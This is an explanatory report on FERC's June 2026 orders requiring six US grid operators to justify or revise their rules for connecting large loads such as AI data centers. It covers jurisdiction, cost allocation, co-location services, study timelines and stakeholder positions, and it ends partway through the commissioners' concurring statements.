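# Reactions to FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting AI data centers to the grid

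## How large power users connect to the US grid, and what each side wanted before June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting very large power users. The main reason was AI data centers, the biggest of which draw as much power as a city. The orders followed eight months of public argument in which regulators, utilities, grid operators, technology companies, power producers and consumer advocates told FERC what they wanted. Much of what they said after June is hard to understand without knowing those requests.

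### The grid and the people who run it

FERC is an independent agency with five commissioners. It works mostly by accepting, rejecting or replacing tariffs, and it doesn't build power lines or run power plants. A tariff is the filed, legally binding document that sets a utility's or grid operator's rates, terms and procedures. The Federal Power Act requires those terms to be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory.

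In much of the country, a grid operator, formally called a regional transmission organization (RTO) or independent system operator (ISO), runs its region's high-voltage network and power market. FERC sent its June orders to six of these operators. PJM, the largest, covers all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. MISO serves the Midwest and part of the South, SPP the central plains, CAISO most of California, ISO-NE New England, and NYISO New York State.

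Transmission owners, mostly utilities, own the lines that grid operators run. They keep the right to file the parts of the tariff that concern their transmission revenues, according to the National Law Review's *FERC "Show Cause Orders" Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). A grid operator therefore cannot rewrite all of its own tariff, which complicates changes to who pays. Most of the Southeast and much of the West have no grid operator, and each utility there runs its own part of the network.

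### From request to energization

The US has no national procedure for connecting a large load, the industry's term for a very large power user. New York's procedure is among the easiest to follow because *Comments of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc* (2025) describes it step by step.

The developer first files a request, which NYISO handles if the project exceeds 10 megawatts (MW) and connects at 115 kilovolts (kV) or above, or if it is at least 80 MW and connects at a lower voltage. NYISO's engineers then carry out a system impact study to assess how the new demand would affect the transmission system's reliability. The study may identify network upgrades, though its results are not binding at this stage. These upgrades are additions to the shared grid, such as a rebuilt line or a new transformer, that must be in place before the project can get reliable service.

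If the developer decides to proceed, the transmission owner does a facilities study to determine the final list of upgrades. The two then sign an interconnection agreement, which fixes the cost and timing of the work. After construction, the utility switches on the supply, a step called energization. Data centers often increase their power use in stages over several years.

In other regions the grid operator does much less. PJM (2025) told FERC that local distribution utilities and transmission owners in its territory run the process for connecting large loads, under state retail rules. PJM has no queue for loads like the one it has for power plants.

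NYISO's queue grew from six large load projects totaling 1,045 MW in 2022 to more than 40 totaling over 10,000 MW by November 2025.

A data center also needs a retail contract, and the terms of those contracts have changed quickly. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state utility regulators, described several examples in a letter to FERC (NARUC, 2026). Virginia's regulators created a rate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers, with a minimum contract of 14 years and minimum charges based on the capacity the customer reserves. Ohio's regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio under which data centers above 25 MW owe a minimum demand charge (85 percent for the largest) even if they use less power than planned, and pay a fee if they leave early. During that process, AEP Ohio's forecast of new load fell from about 30,000 MW to 5,600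 MW. The drop suggests that many requests were never serious, although some developers may have taken real projects elsewhere.

Most of the other questions depend on who pays for network upgrades. Utilities have traditionally treated upgrades as shared infrastructure and recovered the cost through regional transmission rates, which all customers pay, according to analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose work is summarized in ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules to Power Up More 'Large Load'*. When one new customer needs a very expensive upgrade, the traditional method leads to cost shifting, in which existing customers pay for an upgrade the newcomer caused.

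### Where federal authority stops

The division of authority over electricity between Washington and the states goes back to a 1927 Supreme Court case about a Rhode Island plant that sold electricity to Massachusetts. The Court held that Rhode Island could not regulate the sale, and no federal agency had the authority to, so it went unregulated. Congress closed the gap in 1935. Under section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales to buyers who resell the power. States kept authority over retail sales, local distribution and power plants, and they make most decisions about what to build and where.

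The division between federal and state authority is unclear for a data center that connects directly to a high-voltage line, because it uses the interstate transmission system, which FERC regulates, and also buys power at retail, which states regulate.

State regulators think existing law gives states authority over connecting large power users. In its *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), NARUC argued that authority over retail service includes connecting retail customers of any size. It cited section 212(h) of the Act, which bars FERC from ordering a utility to carry power directly to an end user, and noted that FERC had never tried to regulate load connections in the decades it could have done so.

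The leading precedent, *New York v. FERC* (2002), supports both sides. The Supreme Court wrote that FERC's authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the power goes to a reseller or to a consumer, which favors federal control. But the Court also let FERC decline to regulate the transmission part of "bundled" retail sales, where a utility sells power and delivery at one price, and it noted FERC's assurance that states would keep their authority over local service. More recently, FERC has been cautious. In 2025 it rejected a large load tariff from Tri-State, a wholesale power cooperative, because parts of it appeared to intrude on retail rate regulation.

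Even the physical boundary between transmission and local distribution is unclear. FERC draws it with a seven-factor test. The factors include whether a facility is close to retail customers, whether power flows into it but rarely out, and whether it runs at reduced voltage. NRG Energy (2025), a power producer and retailer, complained that some disputes under the test had taken years and that no public map shows the boundary.

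### Section 205, section 206 and the show cause order

A tariff can change in two ways. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator proposes a change to its own tariff, and FERC accepts it if the new terms are just and reasonable, even if better terms are possible. Under section 206, FERC acts on its own initiative or on a complaint. FERC has a heavier burden here because it must find the existing tariff unlawful before it can set a replacement.

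A show cause order opens a section 206 case. In the order, FERC explains why a tariff appears unlawful and tells the grid operator to defend it or describe changes that would fix the problem.

In a rulemaking, FERC proposes a general rule, takes comments, issues a final version and then reviews filings from every utility the rule covers, including those in regions without a grid operator. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as a "pre-proposal", comes before the proposed rule. The R Street Institute, a think tank, observed that many FERC rulemakings take years. By contrast, a show cause case applies only to the parties FERC names, and FERC can tailor the remedy to their tariff.

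### The test case in PJM

Before 2026, FERC had used a show cause order on data centers in a dispute over co-location, the siting of a large load at or next to the power plant that supplies it. Developers like co-location because it can reduce the upgrades they need. The best-known example was Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with Amazon as the data center customer. FERC ruled on that arrangement in November 2024, the same day it held a conference on co-location, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*.

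Three weeks later Constellation, another owner of power plants, filed a complaint that PJM's tariff had no rules for generators wanting to serve co-located load. FERC (2025) made that complaint part of a wider section 206 case, which it opened on 20 February 2025 by ordering PJM and its transmission owners to show cause.

The dispute centered on money. A data center beside a power plant may take little from the grid on most days but may need it when the plant shuts down. Exelon's utilities had earlier proposed to make such loads their transmission customers. In a filing quoted by the trade publication Utility Dive, Constellation objected that this would apply "whether such load takes service or not". PJM's independent market monitor worried about co-location deals that would push costs onto everyone else in the market.

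FERC decided the case on 18 December 2025, unanimously. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because the tariff lacked clear and consistent terms for serving co-located load, and because it offered no transmission service suited to customers who are willing and able to limit what they draw. As Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* (2025) sets out, PJM had to create three alternatives to its standard service:

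- Interim non-firm service lets a load connect while the transmission provider is still building the upgrades for full service. "Non-firm" means that the provider can interrupt it.
- Firm contract demand service guarantees delivery up to an agreed number of megawatts. On-site generation covers the rest.
- Non-firm contract demand service works in the same way, but the provider can interrupt it.

The commissioners also struck down PJM's rules on generation on the customer's side of the utility meter ("behind-the-meter" generation). Under those rules, PJM did not fully count the loads behind such generators when it planned for enough supply to meet peak demand with a safety margin ("resource adequacy"). FERC ordered new rules, with a transition for some existing customers.

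Power producers were pleased with the order. Todd Snitchler, head of their trade group, the Electric Power Supply Association, called it a "first step". PJM had wanted FERC to wait until it dealt with large loads nationally.

The pleasure faded when PJM filed its plans in January and February 2026. The plans required generators serving co-located load to give up some of their rights to sell capacity and to pay all upgrade costs. They also set a 50 MW threshold that limited netting, which means subtracting on-site generation from a customer's demand before calculating its transmission charges. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the large technology companies and other data center owners, told FERC that the proposals "will not enable commercially viable arrangements", Utility Dive reported. The power producer Vistra predicted long delays and unreasonable rates. In April 2026 FERC sent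 parts of the plan back for revision, and Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) put the likely start of the full scheme in 2027. Even with accelerated deadlines, service in this one region would therefore start about two years after the show cause order.

### The Energy Secretary's fourteen principles

While the PJM case was still open, Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to settle the matter nationwide. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, a rarely used provision that lets the secretary propose rules to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. His letter of 23 October 2025 and the attached draft notice, published as the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), asked for final action by 30 April 2026. FERC had to consider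 the proposal but did not have to adopt it, as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025).

Wright conceded that FERC had not historically exercised authority over load connections, but he wrote that connections made directly to the interstate transmission system fall "squarely" within that authority. He gave four arguments. First, connecting a large load is part of open-access transmission service, just as connecting a power plant is. Second, it directly affects wholesale rates, which FERC alone regulates. Third, regulating the connection leaves the retail sale to the states. Fourth, anyone who connects to the transmission system does so to obtain transmission service, so reading the Act otherwise would defeat its purpose.

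The model was FERC's treatment of power plants. In 2003 FERC standardized connection procedures for plants above 20 MW, and in 2023 it required transmission providers to study them in groups, with larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. Wright proposed to carry much of that over to loads, and to "hybrid facilities" that share a connection point with a generator. Condensed, his principles were these:

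1. FERC's authority covers only direct connections to transmission facilities, as the seven-factor test identifies them.
2. The rules apply to new loads above 20 MW, including those at hybrid facilities.
3. Where practicable, transmission providers study loads and hybrids together with power plants.
4. Applicants post standard deposits, show readiness and pay penalties for withdrawing.
5. Studies of a hybrid rest on the rights it requests to inject power into the grid or withdraw it.
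6. Hybrids install equipment that stops them from exceeding those rights.
7. Loads that accept curtailment (a required cut in their power use) get faster studies, as do hybrids that also let the grid operator control their output. Wright asked whether 60 days would be enough.
8. Loads and hybrids pay 100 percent of the network upgrades that the studies assign to them, possibly with credits later.
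9. Customers get the same option as generators to build facilities themselves.
10. An existing plant that wants to leave the market in part to serve a new load on its site first undergoes a reliability study, and pays for any upgrades.
11. Utilities serving large loads pay for transmission according to the load's withdrawal rights.
12. They pay for ancillary services, which keep the grid stable from moment to moment, according to peak demand, with no deduction for on-site generation.
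13. A transition plan covers projects already under study.
14. Utilities serving large loads meet all reliability standards and tariff terms.

Principle 5 matters most for co-location. In Wright's example, a 500 MW data center with a 600 MW power plant could ask for 100 MW of injection rights and no withdrawal rights. Principle 11 would then base its transmission charge on zero withdrawal.

### What the camps asked for

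About 175 parties filed initial comments, most of them by 21 November 2025. By April 2026, the record exceeded 3,500 pages.

State regulators were the group closest to agreement among themselves. All 19 state commissions that filed raised concerns about jurisdiction, according to NARUC's *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025). NARUC asked FERC to hold a two-day conference with state officials in January 2026 instead of issuing a quick rule. If FERC went ahead with a rule, NARUC wanted it to allow regional flexibility, make large loads pay the full cost of upgrades and apply the seven-factor test properly. The states and Wright therefore agreed that large loads should pay these costs in full, but disagreed about who should enforce that. OPSI (2025), the organization of state commissions in PJM's territory, likewise asked FERC to respect state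 oversight of retail service, though Ohio's commission abstained from the vote on OPSI's comments.

In its April 2026 letter, NARUC also rejected a suggestion by some participants at a federal and state meeting that winter that states lack the means to charge large loads for transmission. "There is no regulatory gap", it wrote. It conceded only that grid operators might not be giving state commissions detailed enough cost information.

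Utilities shared the legal concern but were more open to FERC acting. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked for a threshold of 100 MW, five times Wright's figure, and said FERC could make useful reforms without addressing the most sensitive jurisdictional questions. It also wanted reliability studies before any existing plant left the grid to serve a data center. The Large Public Power Council, a group of big publicly owned utilities, called FERC's authority over the terms of load connection "far from clear". APPA (2025), the association of community-owned utilities, asked FERC to respect jurisdictional lines and protect existing customers. Duke Energy, whose largest utilities lie outside any grid operator's territory, was among those who wanted a rule that applied only in regions with a grid operator.

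American Transmission Co., which owns lines in Wisconsin, was more concerned about rapid swings in power demand. It wrote that some AI data centers raise and lower their draw by hundreds of megawatts from one second to the next, and compared this to switching the city of Madison on and off repeatedly. It also wanted FERC to drop competitive bidding for transmission projects, which it estimated adds 18 to 24 months to construction.

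Grid operators commonly asked for room to design their own rules. MISO warned that a uniform federal approach could delay connections and hinder better ideas. NYISO asked for regional variations and for freedom to decide how to fit loads around its group studies of power plants, which it had only just begun. It also wanted a clearer statement of how far FERC's jurisdiction extends.

PJM raised the most detailed doubts. It doubted that anyone could finish a connection study in 60 days, because stability studies alone take about six months. It asked whether a 20 MW threshold would clog the process with small projects, and estimated that it would need at least another year to implement a final rule. PJM asked FERC to focus on nearer-term guidance about matters clearly within federal authority, starting with resource adequacy. It also worried that connecting loads quickly and managing shortages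 later could weaken the grid.

On 24 October 2025, one day after Wright's letter, SPP filed its own plan under section 205. It proposed a 90-day study for a new load together with the generation meant to serve it. PJM cautioned that the 90 days end with an agreement on paper. "No shovel is in the ground", it said. FERC approved SPP's plan in January 2026.

The technology companies sided with Wright to some extent. The Data Center Coalition complained that a patchwork of state rules causes delay and uncertainty. Microsoft named access to power as the biggest obstacle to its US expansion and favored studying loads and generation together. But the Coalition also urged "a measured approach" that would keep the states as partners. Meta recommended guidance, best practices and, where appropriate, minimum standards, because it feared that a detailed national rule would slow down utilities that already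 connect data centers well. NARUC quoted these filings as support for its own position, which slightly overstates their agreement. In the quoted passage, Meta objected to uniformity, and Equinix, another data center company on NARUC's list, expressly took no view on whether federal or state government should be in charge.

Data center companies accepted flexibility as a choice that earned a faster connection, but firmly opposed making it a condition of service. In 2025 PJM suggested cutting power to new large loads first during grid emergencies, in return for exempting them from capacity charges. Developers strongly opposed the plan, saying that it was incompatible with their need for continuous power and singled them out among industrial users. In December the Data Center Coalition and a group of PJM power producers asked FERC to dismiss a complaint that would have let PJM refuse loads it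 could not serve reliably, Utility Dive reported.

The power producers split over Wright's plan. NRG, which was redeveloping power plant sites for data centers, strongly supported it and wanted it to go further. It proposed a presumption that any load connecting at 230 kV or above falls under the federal process, which would avoid most arguments over the seven-factor test, and it wanted no size threshold. It also suggested replacing first come, first served with open seasons, in which applicants compete for connection capacity during a fixed window, as gas pipeline customers have done for decades. NRG accepted that loads should pay, at least initially, for all the upgrades they cause. Talen told FERC that the rulemaking would lead to litigation with the states and was "not the right forum" for moving fast. Talen and Constellation already had business that depended on the PJM case, which was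 closer to a ruling.

NASUCA, the national association of the state consumer advocates who represent households before regulators, called the proposal an "unprecedented expansion" of FERC's jurisdiction in its *Motion to Intervene and Initial Comments* (2025) and the April deadline patently unreasonable. Its most substantial argument was that, read literally, the proposal would let a data center bypass the local utility and buy from the wholesale market or from a generator next door, even in states where one utility has the exclusive right to serve a territory. NASUCA also noticed that principle 8 assigns upgrade costs to "load" rather than "large load", and feared that someone might use the wording to charge ordinary customers. That reading is hard to reconcile with principle 2, which limits the reforms to new loads above 20 MW, but the objection shows how little the advocates trusted the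 draft to protect households.

The Joint Consumer Advocates, representing Pennsylvania and Delaware, were more supportive. They favored federal regulation of the transmission and wholesale side of large load connections, provided that states kept their existing authority. In their reply comments, joined by Illinois, they called for "cooperative federalism" and for clear rules on curtailment, which data center growth might make necessary.

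Two other filings did not fit neatly into these camps. The Steel Manufacturers Association warned that new electric arc furnaces, unlike data centers, almost certainly could not afford to pay for all their upgrades. It asked that new loads stay under state authority, with a faster federal route for data centers delayed at the state level. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which campaigns for new transmission, objected that the proposal left out transmission lines (ACEG, 2025).

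FERC missed Wright's deadline. On 16 April 2026, three days after NARUC's letter, it announced that it would act by the end of June in a way that was "quick, efficient, and legally durable". The phrase "legally durable" addressed a worry that nearly every camp had raised. FERC also listed what it had done in the meantime, including the PJM order and the approval of SPP's plan, and invited utilities to keep filing their own proposals under section 205. Wright's proposal remained the lead item on the agenda for the 18 June meeting until the day before, when FERC added six show cause orders.

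## What the six orders of 18 June 2026 required

All five commissioners voted for the six orders, and each wrote a concurring statement. In each order, FERC preliminarily found that the grid operator's tariff "appears to be" unjust and unreasonable. It did not change the tariff that day, but gave the operator and its transmission owners 60 days to respond.

The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), gave PJM and its transmission owners three ways to respond. They could defend the existing tariff, explain what changes would fix it if FERC later found it unlawful, or file their own changes under section 205. FERC said it would much prefer the third option, and noted that it had encouraged such filings in April but PJM had made none. New terms would take effect only once FERC accepted a section 205 filing or set a replacement itself.

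If FERC finds the tariff unlawful, it can order refunds back to the day the Federal Register published notice of the case. FERC also wrote that it did not want to upset existing deals. It said any new terms should come with a transition period, and parties close to signing an agreement should have time to finish.

### Large loads and the customers who serve them

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of 50 MW or more, connects above 69 kV, and is not part of a co-location arrangement. PJM could propose a different definition to suit its network. SPP already had its own definition, which uses the same 50 MW threshold above 69 kV but also includes loads of 10 MW or more at lower voltages.

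The new terms would apply to the "Eligible Customer", the party that buys transmission service on the data center's behalf. This is typically a utility or another power supplier rather than the data center itself. A data center can be an Eligible Customer only where state law or a utility's voluntary offer lets it buy transmission separately from power. Summaries of the orders often omit this distinction and write "large load customer" throughout. It matters because FERC bases its claim to authority on the transmission service that the utility buys, not on the retail sale to the data center.

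The definition of an Eligible Customer varies slightly among grid operators. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the definitions are decades older than today's data centers. Some disputes over who may request service seem likely.

### Applications and studies

When a PJM transmission owner's study of a new load shows a need for new equipment, the owner puts a "supplemental project" into its local plan, and PJM checks only that the project does no harm to the wider grid. PJM's tariff has no study rules specific to large loads. FERC worried that this would lead to disputes over how owners do the studies, leave risks to the grid undetected and fail to deter speculative requests. It told PJM to explain why the tariff was lawful without the following provisions, or to propose them:

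- The grid operator or transmission owner accepts applications on a rolling basis. Applicants pay a non-refundable fee and meet milestones or make financial commitments that grow as the study advances.
- Applicants disclose any similar request pending for the same data center. Developers often file several requests for one project to compare prices and dates, which inflates demand forecasts.
- The study takes no more than 60 to 90 calendar days. It ends in a report listing the facilities needed, with a non-binding estimate of their cost and construction time.
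- The study takes account of how the load behaves, including any willingness to cut its draw when the grid is strained.
- Once connected, the customer supplies hourly forecasts and live data, keeps to limits on how fast the load may rise or fall, and meets rules on staying connected through brief disturbances. It also pays for equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load remotely in an emergency.

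A standard service agreement would make the operating rules enforceable. FERC left most of the figures open, but SPP's rules give an idea of the scale. SPP charges a $10,000 application fee and takes a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the load needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical events. A large load can't raise or lower its demand by more than 20 MW per minute unless SPP directs otherwise. That limit would prohibit the swings of hundreds of megawatts per second that American Transmission Co. had complained about.

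This category also covers what FERC calls alternative transmission technologies, which increase how much power existing lines can deliver. They include advanced conductors, devices that steer power onto less crowded lines, and dynamic line ratings, which adjust a line's permitted load to actual conditions such as the weather. Trade groups for these technologies told FERC that the technologies can add capacity within one to three years. FERC suggested that every large load study consider them, whether or not the customer asks. If the engineers chose a conventional upgrade instead, the report would have to show that the alternatives were not feasible, or would be neither cheaper nor faster. FERC stressed that it was not mandating their use.

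### Who pays when the data center falls short

Suppose a utility asks for 400 MW of transmission service for a new data center, and the transmission owner spends $200 million on upgrades to provide it. The owner adds that cost to its revenue requirement, the total it may collect each year from all transmission customers in its zone. Each customer's bill depends on its demand at peak times. If the data center uses only 100 MW, the utility pays transmission charges on 100 MW, and the other customers cover much of the cost of the upgrades.

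FERC found that PJM's tariff had no adequate protection against this. It proposed a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and the Eligible Customer. The customer would guarantee a minimum contribution to the revenue requirement and post collateral for it. As a starting point, FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts requested (400 in the example, not 100), but it was open to other methods, including ones that allow for a data center's gradual increase in use. The owner would credit the payments against its revenue requirement, which lowers what everyone else pays.

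Wright had proposed a simpler rule under which large loads would pay 100 percent of the cost of upgrades assigned to them. FERC's version mainly protects against projects that shrink or never materialize. It also does not change regional cost allocation, which is a significant gap. PJM spreads half the cost of its major regional projects across all its zones by their share of demand, and data centers can help trigger those projects. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

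Some transmission owners already had agreements directly with data centers. FERC held that any agreement in which a data center guarantees payments toward federal transmission rates must be filed with it, but it did not propose to make agreements with transmission owners compulsory. It asked whether such an agreement could replace the data center's agreement with the utility, so that the data center would not have to post collateral twice.

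FERC also complained that although PJM publishes project costs and lists "load growth" as a reason for building, it doesn't identify the projects that large loads made necessary. State regulators had told FERC that they couldn't charge the right customers for those projects without being able to see the costs. FERC therefore asked for a single searchable page showing the large loads proposed in each zone, the upgrades each request needs and their estimated cost. The proposal covers only upgrades from local planning, so it wouldn't clarify the regional costs either.

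### Co-location, and the other PJM order of the same day

FERC's news release lists five categories of reform for every grid operator, but the PJM order has only four. FERC was already addressing co-location in PJM through the case it decided in December 2025.

White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026) describes this category for the other regions. A power plant serving a co-located load could ask to connect at less than its full output, which may avoid some upgrades. Customers serving co-located loads would pay for two grid services based on the load's total demand, even if the load drew nothing from the grid. These services are regulation, which corrects moment-to-moment imbalances, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout. FERC reasoned that a data center running beside its own plant still relies on a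 stable grid. It also objected to unlimited netting of behind-the-meter generation and wanted a megawatt threshold to limit the practice, as in PJM.

On the same day, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) responded to utilities, industrial customers and others who had challenged or questioned the December decision in the PJM case. It upheld the central finding that PJM's tariff was unlawful, set aside parts of the earlier order, accepted some of PJM's February plan and rejected the rest. It also settled many of the rates and terms for the three new transmission services.

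This order had more immediate legal force than the six show cause orders because FERC had already made its final finding against PJM's tariff. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to file the corresponding tariff language. Another large set of filings, responding to a preliminary finding, was due at the same time. Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes the rehearing order as a sign of what FERC will expect from other grid operators on co-location.

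### Three services for loads that can limit their draw

FERC designed the three PJM services for data centers beside power plants. In the show cause orders, it proposed similar services for flexible loads with no plant on site.

The original case is the easiest to follow. Take a data center that needs 300 MW at its peak. A gas plant on the site supplies 200 MW, and the other 100 MW comes from the grid. Under standard network service, PJM treats all 300 MW as load it must be ready to serve, and bills the customer accordingly. The new services give the customer less, and may require fewer upgrades:

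| Service | If the gas plant fails | If the grid is strained while the plant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network service | Can draw the full 300 MW | Keeps its 100 MW |
| Interim network service | Can draw up to 300 MW if the grid has room | May lose some or all of its 100 MW |
| Firm contract demand of 100 MW | Stays at 100 MW and must do without the other 200 MW | Keeps its 100 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand of 100 MW | Can draw up to 100 MW if the grid has room | May lose some or all of its 100 MW |

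Interim service ends once the upgrades for full service are complete, while the two contract demand services are permanent. With the firm version, PJM plans for and buys generating capacity only for the reserved amount, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The customer must have controls or protection systems that limit its draw to the approved level, so that a gas plant failure does not add 200 MW of unplanned demand to the grid.

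A 300 MW data center without its own power plant might use the same services to reserve 200 MW as firm and 100 MW as non-firm. It would then pause some computing or switch to batteries when the grid operator interrupts the non-firm part. FERC reasoned that a customer who uses less of the system should be able to buy less of it, and that this could avoid unnecessary construction. But FERC acknowledged that engineers decide years ahead which lines to build, and would not know how many future data centers will choose the limited services. It asked the parties how planners should handle that.

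FERC had already approved a version of the interim service for SPP on 5 June 2026. It lets a large load take interruptible service for up to seven years while its supplier arranges enough generation or completes the upgrades for firm service.

### Power plants near the data center

The remaining category concerns power plants that developers build to serve a large load nearby. FERC calls such a load "electrically proximate", for example when it is no more than two substations from the plant.

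A grid operator normally studies a new plant as if its power could flow anywhere in the region, and the study may require expensive upgrades far away. If the plant promises to produce only what the nearby data center is due to use each hour, the two roughly cancel out on the wider grid, and engineers need to study only the local effects. The battery and energy developer Eolian told FERC that one of its PJM generation projects failed because the study did not account for the load expected next door and assigned the project overly costly upgrades.

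FERC offered PJM three possible approaches, which PJM could combine:

1. A faster study and an interim connection for a plant that commits to match the hourly forecast of a nearby or co-located load.
2. A process that lets a new plant and a new load share the connection of an existing plant, provided that the site never sends more power to the grid than the existing agreement allows.
3. A new connection shared by a new plant and a co-located load, with controls that stop any power from flowing out to the grid.

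SPP's 90-day study of loads and generation together was the model for the first approach, but FERC said it did not expect PJM to copy the study. A connection of this kind would not entitle the data center to transmission service. The data center's supplier would still have to arrange that separately, even if the data center planned to draw 0 MW from the grid. FERC left open whether these plants could sell into PJM's energy and capacity markets, and on what terms.

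### The timetable

FERC's one requirement outside tariff matters was that each grid operator report within 30 days on how it intended to ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. The report had to describe proposals already under discussion and give dates for votes and filings. FERC wrote that new demand appeared to be outpacing new supply, and that PJM's existing efforts might fall short. FERC did not require any new supply or set a target for it.

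Nelson and colleagues converted the periods into dates, two of which fall on a Monday because the count ended on a weekend:

- 9 July 2026: last day for outside parties to ask to join the cases.
- 20 July: reports on generation (30 days).
- 3 August: requests for a delay, which FERC calls an abeyance (45 days).
- 17 August: responses to the orders (60 days).
- 16 September: comments on those responses (30 days after the responses).

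An abeyance would give grid operators up to 90 days after the August deadline, until mid-November, to work out section 205 filings with their members. They could request one for some issues and answer the rest on time. FERC warned that it would not grant requests automatically and would look "with great disfavor" on attempts to extend an abeyance.

### What stayed with the states

FERC said states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large loads, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project. States also still decide how utilities recover transmission costs from households and businesses. A cost recovery agreement can therefore protect one utility from paying for another's data center, but it can't by itself protect a household from paying for one served by its own utility. That protection depends on state rates like those in Ohio and Virginia.

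FERC claimed exclusive authority over the process of studying transmission service for large loads. It reasoned that the study determines which upgrades the grid needs, the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, and FERC regulates those rates. This claim is narrower than Wright's, which covered the load's connection itself. FERC wrote that it did not need to settle its authority over other aspects of adding large loads "at this time".

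Lawyers described the result differently. Nelson and colleagues called it one of FERC's most explicit statements on the division of authority over large loads, while White & Case wrote that FERC had declined to assert any new jurisdiction over their connection. The orders support both readings, since FERC was explicit about studies and transmission costs but deliberately said little about the connection.

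### How the orders differ by region

MISO, CAISO, ISO-NE and NYISO had to respond on all five categories, according to Baker Botts. FERC repeated many of its objections across the orders. Akin's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE's Treatment of Large Loads* (2026), for instance, lists the same basic objections about studies and cost shifting that FERC raised against PJM.

The orders differ because the regions already had different arrangements in place. FERC credited PJM for its work on co-location and SPP for its new studies and services. White & Case reports that some regions had a large load process with size and voltage thresholds, but that its studies took about nine months. Elsewhere, transmission owners did the studies under one-off agreements outside the tariff. FERC was also concerned that some grid operators were trying to keep up with data centers by using fast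 reviews meant for urgent local repairs.

PJM faces the most growth. In 2025 it forecast that its peak demand would rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30,000 MW. It has since lowered its 2030 peak forecast by 875 MW. White & Case says PJM expects to host up to 70 percent of future US data centers, but in the order, that figure comes from two groups that promote advanced transmission technology, so it deserves more caution than PJM's own forecast.

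According to FERC's staff presentation *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, the six regions together serve about 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia. The orders do not cover regions without a grid operator, but FERC left Wright's rulemaking docket open.

### Press accounts and the text

The orders give data centers no priority over other customers. The closest thing to a fast lane is the proposed study for power plants that serve a nearby load, and PJM could contest or redesign that too. But The Next Web's *FERC orders a fast lane for data centre grid connections* (2026) and PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026) both presented the orders as an instruction to speed up, a reading FERC encouraged by promising "speed-to-power" in its news release. Howland (2026) was more careful in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection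 decision*, describing orders that "could lead to new rules". Sorg and Paullin (2026) were also more careful in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reporting that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

Bloomberg Law's *US Acts to Speed Up Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026) says the aim is to handle requests for power within 90 days, a process that can now take years. The 90 days cover only the study, and FERC set no limit on the construction of upgrades that follows. A fairer comparison is with the nine months that studies already take in some regions, and 90 days would still be a large improvement on that.

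FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW, which would leave many smaller data centers under existing procedures. The 20 MW threshold sometimes attributed to the orders comes from Wright's October 2025 proposal.

FERC gave grid operators 30 days to explain how they planned to secure enough generating capacity. The Next Web misreported this as a deadline to say how much spare capacity they had. FERC also wanted interconnection costs to fall on the customers who cause them, but its proposed agreement would in most cases bind the utility or other supplier, and states would decide how much of the cost to pass on to the data center. The Next Web's statement that data centers will pay for their own interconnection is therefore too strong.

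## What the commissioners and the Energy Department said in June 2026

The five commissioners emphasized different points in the concurring statements that FERC published with the June orders, and they sometimes gave different descriptions of what they had approved. Concurring statements have no legal force of their own, but grid operators can learn from them what each commissioner will look for in the operators' replies.

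### The five statements

Chairman Laura Swett wrote mostly about procedure, but she opened with who pays. Swett (2026) promised fair cost allocation, transparency for ratepayers, respect for states' rights and "speed to power". She called the status quo in much of the country "not good enough". Sorg and Paullin reported that at the 18 June meeting she said FERC guards against cost shifting among transmission customers, while the states must prevent it among retail customers.

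She also wanted to reassure investors, saying in FERC's news release that the agency was "directing the markets to protect existing deals". That is somewhat more protection than the transition period in the orders provides, because a developer still in early negotiations could end up under the new terms.

Swett was blunter in interviews. She told Bloomberg TV that FERC had to take "interventionist and unprecedented action" (Claims Journal, *US Regulator Makes ‘Interventionist’ Pivot to Speed Data Centers*, 2026). She told POLITICO that FERC was no longer "the old sleepy agency" and that the commissioners were "unified in protecting the American ratepayer" (Tamborrino and Kirkland, *Energy regulator dives into fight over data center connections*, 2026).

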